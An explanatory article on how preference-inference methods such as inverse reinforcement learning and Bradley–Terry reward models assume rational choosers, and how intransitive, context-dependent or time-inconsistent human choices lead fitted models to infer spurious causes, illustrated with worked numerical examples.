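# Spurious causes inferred from human choices when people are assumed to be rational

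## How are preferences inferred from choices, and what is assumed about the chooser?

Choices are the main evidence of what people want, and several fields have methods for inferring preferences from them. Economists estimate from car purchases how much buyers care about price. Machine-learning researchers estimate a driver's goals from recordings of their driving, and AI companies train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Most of these methods assume that the chooser is rational apart from random error. But people also overlook things, forget things and change their minds. A method that leaves this out must attribute the resulting choices to something else, often a desire the person does not have.

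*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a small example. A grocery stocks two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is dull-looking, cheaper and holds more peanuts. A shopper buys the flashy packet because they didn't notice the other one. A robot records the purchase, and its software treats it as a choice between both packets, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

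### Choices, rewards and the rule that links them

The analyst has a record of the purchase and wants to infer the shopper's reward function, which economists call utility. This function gives each outcome, or each action in each situation, a number for how much the person wants it. Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay on the subject that nobody ever observes this function directly. To infer it from the purchase, the analyst needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The model contains everything the analyst believes about rationality and bias. In the peanut example, the analyst wrongly assumed that the shopper takes the better of the two packets on the shelf.

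Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from choices in tasks with successive decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that a programmer supplies and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward from behaviour that is already optimal.

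A state is a situation, such as the position and heading of a car. An action is what the driver signals to the wheel or the brake, and a transition rule gives the chance of each next state. The driver's policy is the rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. For a hurried driver, braking before a bend may bring no immediate reward and still have the highest Q-value.

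According to Skalse and Abate (2023), *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms use one of three behavioural models. The simplest, optimality, assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Under this model, a few mistakes in the recording can rule out every reward except a trivial one, such as zero everywhere, under which all actions are equally good.

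Boltzmann rationality softens this. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The parameter β sets how noisy the choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the behaviour approaches optimality, and serious mistakes become much rarer than minor ones.

Under the third model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for being unpredictable at each step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) says it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a practical reason for the bonus, which is that it lets an algorithm handle suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that any set of demonstrations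 has some probability under the model. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, but its Q-values allow for randomness in the person's later choices, while the Boltzmann model's Q-values are calculated as if the person will act perfectly from the next step onwards.

In the primer's derivation, the algorithm looks for the most random policy whose average totals of certain features, such as distance driven or time spent in traffic, match the demonstrator's. Each feature gets a weight that enforces the match, and the analyst interprets these weights as the person's reward. During fitting, a feature's weight rises whenever the demonstrator accumulates more of it than the current model predicts. The procedure does not check whether the person wanted the feature or ended up with it without seeking it.

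Economists arrived at the same mathematics separately. Their dynamic discrete choice models assume that people always pick the best option, but partly for reasons the researcher cannot see, which makes their choices look random. Rawat and Rust's survey sets out the equivalence in detail. In a one-off choice, the same curve can therefore represent mistakes, a taste for unpredictability, or good reasons that were not recorded. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that reward and noise may have different meanings in methods that produce the same policy.

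### From comparisons to scores

Chatbot developers mostly work with comparisons instead of demonstrations. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to give each answer of an AI system a score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the same approach on simulated behaviour: people watched pairs of short clips and marked which they preferred, and a network learned scores that would account for the marks. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

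P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. Chess ratings use the same idea, since a gap in Elo points translates into a chance of winning. To train the network, developers minimise a loss that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write as an average over all comparisons:

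loss = average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose answer A scores one point more than answer B. Then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73 per cent of the time. Training estimates the gap in scores from people's choices. If they pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.58 at a gap of one and 0.67 at a gap of two. The loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.73 / 0.27), which is 1.0 to one decimal place and matches the original gap. Training can recover only the difference between the scores, because adding five points to both changes no prediction.

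Even in a case this simple, the same verdicts imply different gaps under different behavioural models. The 2017 paper assumed that people respond at random 10 per cent of the time. With that assumption, 73 per cent agreement implies a gap of about 1.13, compared with 1.0 under the plain model. At 95 per cent agreement, the plain model gives a gap of 2.9, while the version with random responses gives an infinite one, because 95 per cent is the most agreement it allows.

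### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that one stable utility underlies the whole data set. In chatbot training, this means that many raters are assumed to share one set of scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of "annotator effects" among the assumptions of Bradley–Terry. If 73 raters firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, the fitted gap is still 1.0, the same as for a single rater who chooses A 73% of the time.

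Models that assign each option a numerical score also assume transitivity, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can be circular when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Bradley–Terry requires more than transitivity, because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A has to beat C 88 per cent of the time.

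Context-independence is the requirement that the relative preference for two options does not depend on what else is on offer or on how someone presents the choice. It follows directly from the exponential form. In Rawat and Rust's notation, with the noise scale set to one, the log-odds of two actions are simply the difference between their Q-values:

log(P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

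The model has no term for a third option, the order of the options on the page or the wording of the question. If one of these changes the odds of choosing a over b, the fitted model can only represent it as a change in how much the person wants a or b.

Finally, the noise is assumed to be unrelated to the options, except under strict optimality, which has no noise. The standard economic version draws an independent random shock for every option from a distribution with a common spread. This doesn't describe someone who makes more mistakes on complicated contracts than on simple ones, or someone who always errs in the same direction. Psychologists call the second kind of error a bias, and it matters most here because an error with a direction looks just like a preference.

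The shopper broke none of these. The grocery example failed on a more basic assumption about which options the person was choosing among. The analyst must also assume something about what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes this person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking.

The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry formulas a useful approximation that often works well. There is no reason to doubt this when the formulas are used to predict the next judgment from the same sort of rater.

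### Why not just copy the behaviour?

A system that only had to reproduce what people do would not need their reward function, because it could learn the policy directly from pairs of states and actions. Skalse and Abate distinguish two aims of IRL. One is imitation, where the reward is a convenient intermediate step and it hardly matters whether it matches what the demonstrator really wanted. The other is to learn the demonstrator's preferences, which the inferred reward must then match.

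One reason to infer the real reward is that it can remain useful when the situation changes. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Rawat and Rust give an example from robotics. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot by an imitation method, and it failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. A robot trained with a method that isolates the reward found a new way to crawl. Rawat and Rust also give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past sales provide almost no evidence of how buyers would respond to a low tax. A group of economists instead estimated buyers' preferences and used them to compute how the market would behave under tax rates nobody had tried.

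The other reason is to do better than the person. A program that accurately imitates a forgetful driver will also miss the exit, but a planner that has the driver's reward can find the route the driver would have wanted. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a 2007 result showing that a policy learned in this way might outperform the human's. Google has applied IRL to 110 million trips in its Maps service and, by Rawat and Rust's account, improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

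Both reasons make a mistake more harmful. A system that imitates the peanut shopper buys the flashy packet now and then, as the shopper does, but a system that maximises the inferred reward will seek out the flashiest and most expensive packet in every shop, including shops where the shopper would have noticed the cheap one.

### Wrong models, and rewards that no data can pin down

A model is misspecified when the process that produced the data differs from the one the model assumes. In Skalse and Abate's notation, the real process g turns a true reward R* into the behaviour g(R*). The analyst assumes a different process f and, with unlimited data, infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). R′ can be wrong even though it fits the data perfectly. For the shopper, g is "takes the best packet in view" and f is "takes the best packet on the shelf". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just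 Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about maximum-entropy models, where the reward fitted under a wrong behavioural model is still well defined but need not be the person's.

Even when the behavioural model is exactly right, the reward may not be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one reward function or one class of equivalent ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result for the maximum-entropy case, where the transition rule and the discount rate are known. Behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary amount for each state that shifts the Q-values of all actions there equally and so changes no choice. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The model then fits perfectly,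 although this reward, read literally, implies that the person wants only to do what they usually do.

If identifiability is poor but the model of the chooser is correct, the true reward is still among the candidates that fit the choices. Under misspecification, it may not be, and adding assumptions to narrow the candidates will only make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer.

A spurious cause is a desire, cost or feature that a fitted model uses to explain choices but that did not produce them, like the shopper's love of packaging. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, describes how the weather can lead to one. People buy cold drinks on warm days, but the sales data don't include temperature. If some recorded variable is correlated with temperature, the model may attribute the taste for cold drinks to that variable.

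Misspecification can look like overfitting, where a model mistakes chance patterns in a small sample for real ones, but more data does not correct it. Someone who picks between a red and a blue packet at random may choose red three times in a row, and an analyst may wrongly infer a preference for red. Thirty more purchases would correct that error. Steinhardt illustrates misspecification with a straight line fitted to a curve. For the curve y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 if the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. More points from the same range only fix the wrong slope more precisely. Pukdee and colleagues prove something similar for reward models. When no set of scores can reproduce people's real preferences, training converges on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, where "closest" depends on how often each pair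 of answers appears in the data. Developers who change the mix of pairs can therefore change the scores even if people's preferences stay the same.

More data on the shopper makes the inference worse. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the shopper values the flashy packet one point more than the cheap, plain one, or one point less. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the probability of a flashy purchase is 0.73 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.27 if the second is, so each flashy purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2.7. After ten trips on which the shopper fails to see the plain packet and buys the flashy one, the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000. Observing an eleventh trip to the same shelf would not correct the error, but moving the plain packet to eye level might.

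## In what ways do human choices break these assumptions?

The peanut shopper had steady preferences but missed a packet. Psychologists and economists have also collected evidence against the assumptions that preferences are transitive, don't depend on context and stay the same over time. Some of this evidence is contested, and several of the effects appear or disappear depending on how experimenters present the options.

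### Intransitive choices

The best-known evidence against transitivity comes from an experiment with five gambles in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so gamble e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the tiny difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in probability between those two would be too large to ignore.

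Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. The first subject preferred a to b 75 per cent of the time, b to c 85 per cent, c to d 80 per cent and d to e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight produced cycles of this kind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

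Tversky counted x as preferred to y if the person chose x more than half the time. If these majority choices form a cycle, they violate a requirement called weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can produce such a cycle without ever having an intransitive preference. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. The professor therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although each day's ranking is transitive.

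For Regenwetter and colleagues, only choice frequencies that no mixture of transitive orderings could produce count as a violation. With up to five options and no ties, it is enough to check the triangle inequality for every three of them:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The professor just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent and x over z 70 per cent has no majority cycle but fails this test with a total of 1.1. If x ranks below y at most 10 per cent of the time, and y below z at most 10 per cent, x can rank below z at most 20 per cent of the time, but this person chooses z over x 30 per cent of the time.

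Tversky's first subject broke the inequality for six sets of three gambles, but by so little that sampling error could explain it (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students broke it significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the inequality significantly, both from the same person.

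But passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person whose preferences cycle in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half will choose each option in a pair half the time, and will pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times as a second kind of evidence. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, so slow choices are more likely to be errors. The researchers infer a preference for x over y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. They applied this method to data from 90 people in two earlier experiments with gambles. Among the cycles of options for which the method could establish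 every preference, an average of 19 per cent were intransitive in one experiment and 14 per cent in the other.

This is probably the strongest evidence that some intransitivity is real, but the percentages are less certain than they look. The method could establish every preference in only 21 per cent of the cycles in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second. It also relies on choice frequencies, which the experiments measured imprecisely. For one pair in a cycle that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present as genuine, the person chose one gamble in 60 per cent of 20 trials, and a fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads at least that often in a quarter of runs.

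How often cycles appear also depends on the experiment's design. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) constructed lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) used the statistical approach of Regenwetter and colleagues and did find violations of transitivity. People's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easy to take in each option as a whole.

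Cycles are less common in tasks that nobody designed to provoke them:

| Source | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) | Pairs of possible public budgets | 69 of 76 people were transitive within every group of comparisons |
| *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) | Purchases across many goods | On average, 7.7 per cent of inconsistencies depended on intransitivity |
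| *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) | Investments under uncertainty | Only a minority of subjects showed intransitivity beyond direct contradictions |

A direct contradiction means choosing x when y was available and, on another occasion, choosing y when x was available. Direct contradictions are much more common than cycles. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, only 13 per cent of subjects avoided them completely, though most contradictions were small. Similarly, only 26 of the 76 participants in the budget study kept the same ranking when the researchers systematically transformed the budgets, even though nearly all were transitive within each group.

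Data pooled from many people can look inconsistent even if each person's choices are consistent. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply 88 per cent for the third. But suppose that 39 per cent of people like Fruit Snacks best, nearly all the others rank them last, and most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si shows that a population like this can produce all three figures even if nobody makes errors or has intransitive preferences.

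### Adding an option

Context-independence requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third appears. A simple counterexample involves no irrationality. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue and changes nothing else. Commuters don't care about the colour, so about half should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus, which changes the odds of driving versus taking a red bus from 1:1 to about 2:1.

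A logit model, the economists' version of the exponential choice rule, instead predicts that the car, the red bus and the blue bus will each get a third of travelers. The model requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1 when the blue bus is added, and the odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1 because they are equally good. It therefore predicts that a third of drivers will switch to the bus only because a second color is available. The error comes from treating the unobserved reasons for taking each bus as independent, when someone who dislikes the red bus will dislike the blue one for the same reasons.

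In this case a new option takes most of its customers from the option it resembles. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported the opposite effect. Suppose two toaster ovens are scored on durability and ease of cleaning. Oven A scores 7 and 5, and oven B scores 5 and 7. A shop adds a third oven that scores 6 and 4. It is worse than A on both, but it is more durable than B and harder to clean. Hardly anyone should want the third oven, but its presence can make more people choose A. This is called the attraction effect, and the third oven is called the decoy.

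The attraction effect is harder to explain away than a majority cycle. If each person has a ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, adding a new option can lower the share of people who choose an existing option but can't raise it. Economists call this regularity. The mixtures of orderings that Regenwetter and colleagues use to explain Tversky's data satisfy regularity, so they cannot produce an attraction effect.

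Simonson described a related effect, the compromise effect, in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). A product tends to gain share when a new option makes it the middle choice. For example, adding an expensive camera may lead some buyers to move from the cheapest model to the one that is now in between. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decision to others. This fits Simonson's explanation that people who are unsure what they want choose the option that is easiest to defend.

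The attraction effect has proved hard to reproduce. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, like the ovens above. It usually did not appear when people tasted a drink or chose between hotel rooms with a stated price and a photograph to show the quality. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results.

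Larger experiments suggest that the kind of attribute matters more than whether people see numbers or pictures. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, found robust attraction effects for visible attributes that have a magnitude, such as the volume of a bottle, in a sample of 4,602 adults. For attributes without a magnitude, such as colour, the effect reversed in a sample of 6,005 adults, and the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. An analyst therefore can't correct for decoys by adding a fixed bonus to the better of two similar options, because the bonus would have to be positive for some products and negative for others.

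### Choosing one gamble and paying more for the other

Context also includes how someone asks for a preference. A safe gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a long shot with a 20 per cent chance of $45 are both worth $9 on average. A person may choose the safe gamble but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, say $8 for the safe gamble and $12 for the long shot. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a survey of research on this pattern, reports that people quite often choose the gamble they value less highly, and that several experiments have found this.

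If we take the prices at face value, the person's preferences form a cycle. The long shot is as good as $12, which is better than $8, which is as good as the safe gamble, which the person prefers to the long shot. But the prices and the choice may not measure the same thing. Braga calls this a violation of procedure invariance, the principle that two valid ways of asking should produce the same ranking. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price, and to the chance of winning when they choose.

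If that explanation is right, each method on its own could give consistent answers. An analyst who saw only the prices would conclude that the person likes long shots, and one who saw only the choices would conclude the opposite.

### Preferences that change as a reward gets closer

The discount rate γ in the standard models shrinks the value of a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A common formula for the present value of an amount A after a delay D is

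V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Take someone with k = 0.1 per week who can have $100 now or $108 in a week. The later payment is worth 108 / 1.1 = $98.18 to them, so they take the $100. Now move both payments ten weeks into the future. The $100 is worth 100 / 2 = $50.00 and the $108 is worth 108 / 2.1 = $51.43, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. When the ten weeks have passed, they face the original choice again and take the $100 after all.

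A constant discount rate cannot produce this reversal. Ten more weeks of delay multiply both values by γ to the power of ten, so their order stays the same. The person waits in both cases if the weekly γ is above 0.926, and in neither if it is lower. A hyperbolic discounter may make no random errors and have transitive preferences at every moment, but their preferences in one week conflict with their preferences in another.

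How often people behave like this depends on what they are choosing. Choices about money are hard to interpret, because someone may take the $100 today if they don't trust the experimenter to pay later, or if they can borrow and save elsewhere. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about when to do tedious tasks. They found very little time-inconsistency for money and considerably more for work, which people tended to put off when the time came to do it. Studies that only use payments may therefore understate time-inconsistency in everyday life, where much of what people postpone is effort.

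### Random error and systematic deviation

The standard models allow for inconsistency. A Boltzmann-rational person with a low β often makes choices that contradict each other, but over many repetitions, their choice frequencies settle into a pattern that a single set of scores can reproduce.

The choices of Tversky's first subject don't fit this pattern. The four choices between neighbouring gambles correspond to gaps of 1.10, 1.73, 1.39 and 1.73 in log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry these gaps add up to 5.95, so the subject should choose a over e more than 99 per cent of the time, but did so only 15 per cent of the time. Lowering β shrinks all the gaps together and pulls every prediction towards 50 per cent, but the model can't predict less than 50 per cent for a over e as long as the subject favours the first gamble in each neighbouring pair.

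Systematic deviations from rationality shift choices in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur, for example when a decoy is among the options, when the question is about price, or when a reward is immediate.

Regenwetter's professor makes no errors and has no bias, but still doesn't fit the standard models. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the professor's choices gives all three meeting places the same score, as if a person with a firm preference every day were tossing a coin. Fitting such a model can therefore be a problem whether Tversky or Regenwetter is right about what causes the cycles, because no set of scores represents intransitive preferences, and one set isn't enough for preferences that vary from day to day.

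## How does a wrong model turn an inconsistency into a spurious cause?

Software that fits a choice model finds the parameters whose predictions come closest to the data, so it returns a set of scores even when no scores could reproduce the choices. If something that affected the choices has no term in the model, the software attributes its influence to the existing terms. Which terms are affected depends on what the analyst recorded and how often each situation came up.

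### What counts as the closest fit

If people choose A over B with probability p and a model predicts q, the usual measure of the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the predicted probability q equals the true probability p, and large errors increase it far more than small ones. If p is 0.7, the divergence is 0.006 when q is 0.65, 0.08 when q is 0.5 and 0.58 when q is 0.2.

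Pukdee and colleagues define the closest Bradley–Terry approximation as the one with the smallest average divergence over all the comparisons in the data. Hjort (1990) had already shown in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* that the same holds for logistic regression, the wider family to which Bradley–Terry belongs. Hjort calls the parameters that minimise this average "least false". They change with the sample unless one set of parameter values is exactly right, in which case that set is the least false for any sample. When no set is exactly right, two laboratories that study the same phenomenon but select different cases will be estimating different values, even though neither has miscalculated. The slope of the straight line that Steinhardt fits to a curve changes with the sample for the same reason.

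Hjort's derivation includes a condition that makes such fits easy to check by hand. At the least false parameters, the model correctly predicts the total amount of each recorded feature in the chosen options. When every item has its own score, the model therefore gets each item's total number of wins right. It can still be wrong about every pair, as long as its errors cancel out.

Learned scores can settle close to their target even when the model is wrong, so checking only whether they have settled can miss the problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of simulated comparisons, one that followed Bradley–Terry and one that violated it but had the same closest-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the data that followed the model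 and 6.6 for the data that didn't.

### Where the misfit ends up

The utility function in a choice model is a latent variable, which means nobody observes it. Fitting the model only adjusts this variable until the predicted purchases resemble the real ones. Steinhardt warns that calling the variable "the utility function" does not make it the buyer's real one, and that the buyer's preferences may not even take the form of a utility function.

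Steinhardt's example of cold drinks on warm days illustrates the effect this adjustment can have. Suppose a café's customers choose iced tea over hot tea 80 per cent of the time on warm days and 20 per cent on cool days. Half the days are warm, and the sales records don't include the temperature.

If something in the records rises and falls with the temperature, the model will use it instead. If a café put tables outside on every warm day and no others, the model would give the tables a weight of 2.8, the difference between log-odds of 1.4 and −1.4. The owner might then put tables out on cold days, expecting to sell more iced tea.

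If the records don't include the weather, a model that allows for uncertainty about tastes can increase that uncertainty to fit the choices. The analyst may then conclude from the wide spread of utilities that some customers love iced tea and others love hot tea, when all of them want a cold drink in the heat.

A model with one fixed utility per drink can explain inconsistent choices only by moving the utilities closer together and treating the variation as random error. Here both teas get the same utility, so the customers look indifferent, although on any given day they strongly prefer one of them.

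Steinhardt expects some mixture of these effects in practice. Squeezed utilities hide a preference. A correlated variable falsely explains one, and because it also improves the predictions, a procedure that rewards good predictions will use it if possible.

### A decoy that looks like a taste for badges

The attraction effect is hard to reproduce, but suppose it occurs in one shop. Customers who choose between headphones A and B pick B half the time. When the shop's website also lists a decoy, a third pair slightly worse than B in every respect, 65 per cent of those who buy A or B pick B. The website happens to put a green badge on B whenever it lists the decoy, but no customer cares about the badge.

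An analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each product and a weight for the badge, but no term for the rest of the menu. On menus without the badge, A and B sell equally well, so they get equal scores. On menus with the badge, the log-odds of choosing B are ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. The badge is the only term that differs between the two kinds of menu, so the model gives it a weight of 0.62.

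This model fits the data perfectly. But if the shop keeps the badge and drops the decoy, the model predicts that 65 per cent of customers will choose B, when only 50 per cent actually will.

The badge and the decoy don't have to coincide exactly. Suppose half the menus list the decoy, and the badge appears on 80 per cent of those and on 20 per cent of the others. B's share is then 62 per cent with the badge and 53 per cent without it. The model gives the badge a weight of 0.37 and B an advantage of 0.12 over A, but neither number corresponds to anything the customers want.

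If the analyst does not record the badge, the decoy's influence goes into B's score. When half the menus list the decoy, B's overall share is 57.5 per cent and its advantage is ln(0.575 / 0.425) = 0.30. When nine-tenths list it, the share is 63.5 per cent and the advantage is 0.55. An analyst who compared the two data sets might conclude that B had become more popular, even though only the menus had changed.

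An analyst who chose between the models with an ordinary model comparison would also include the badge. If the decoy is on half the menus and the badge always appears beside it, 1,000 purchases are roughly 100,000 times more probable under the model that includes the badge than under the one that leaves it out.

### A cycle that passes for noise, or for a ranking

Suppose that people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, each item wins 70 per cent of the time against one rival and 30 per cent against the other, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. The fitted model matches these totals by giving all three items the same score. It therefore predicts 50 per cent for every pair and treats the cycle as noise, as it does with Regenwetter's professor.

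Now suppose that there are ten comparisons of A with B and ten of B with C for every one of C with A. Out of every 21 comparisons, A wins an average of 7 against B and 0.3 against C. If x is the gap between neighbouring scores, it has to satisfy

10 · σ(x) + σ(2x) = 7.3

which gives x = 0.63. The model now ranks A above B and B above C, and it predicts that A beats C 78 per cent of the time:

| Comparison | Truth | Prediction from equal numbers | Prediction from lopsided numbers |
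|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| A over C | 30% | 50% | 78% |

The prediction for A and C is badly wrong, with a divergence of 0.52, but that pair makes up only one comparison in 21. Averaged over the lopsided data, the divergence is 0.03, compared with 0.08 for equal scores. The fit therefore does better on the common pairs by doing worse on the rare one.

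Which item ranks first depends on which pair is rarely compared. If that pair is A and B, the ranking is B, C, A, and if it is B and C, the ranking is C, A, B. Any of the three items can rank first, even though each person's preferences stay the same whichever pair is rare.

A ranking like this easily turns into a spurious cause once the items have features. Suppose A, B and C are chatbot answers of 300, 200 and 100 words, and length is the model's only feature. On the lopsided data, length gets a weight of 0.63 per hundred words, so raters appear to like long answers, but on the balanced data its weight is zero.

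If a model is too rigid, lopsided data can reverse a preference even when people are perfectly consistent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The language model has one adjustable parameter, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, training makes the first more likely because it beats the third. This makes the second response less likely even though it is the best, and would happen even with unlimited clean data.

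### Why no feature of a single item can explain a cycle

A model with more features would remove the length effect if it could represent the cycle, but features of single items cannot do that. Whatever the scores are, their differences around a cycle add up to zero:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the total around the cycle is zero. But in the data, each step around the cycle has log-odds of 0.85, and the three steps add up to 2.54.

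A feature of one item, such as its length or price, affects the predictions through that item's score, so it cancels as well. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) use this fact to split preferences into a part that scores can represent and a part that runs in cycles. They warn that a model without the cyclic part distorts both the ranking and the effects it attributes to features.

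A feature of the pair can explain a cycle. Suppose the screen always showed A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. A model with a bonus of 0.85 for the answer on the left would fit all three comparisons perfectly. This explanation may be correct, because raters may favour whatever they see first. But if the layout was a coincidence and the raters were weighing different qualities in different comparisons, the bonus is another spurious cause.

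Some models can represent cycles without extra features because they don't give each item a single score. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, mentions one by Causeur and Husson that gives each item two coordinates, which place it on a plane instead of in a ranking.

### Why cycles often go unnoticed

An analyst with plenty of comparisons of all three pairs could at least notice that the model's predictions were wrong. But if the data include no comparisons of C with A, gaps of 0.85 reproduce the other two pairs exactly, and the model predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time. Nothing in the data contradicts this prediction, although the true figure is still 30 per cent.

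Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove a general version of this for comparisons with numerical results, such as margins of victory. If the compared pairs form a tree, linking the items without closing a loop, scores always fit the results exactly. Their tests can detect an inconsistency only if the data include all three comparisons of some inconsistent triple.

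Even then, a weak test may miss the misfit. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons of every pair and cycles in two triples. A classical test from 1940, which counts cyclic triples, detected the misfit in 8 per cent of runs, and the new test in 82 per cent. When they applied the new test to nine seasons of American professional basketball, it rejected the assumption of consistent scores in every season. Analysts routinely rank sports teams with models that make this assumption and, according to Singh and Davidov, rarely check it.

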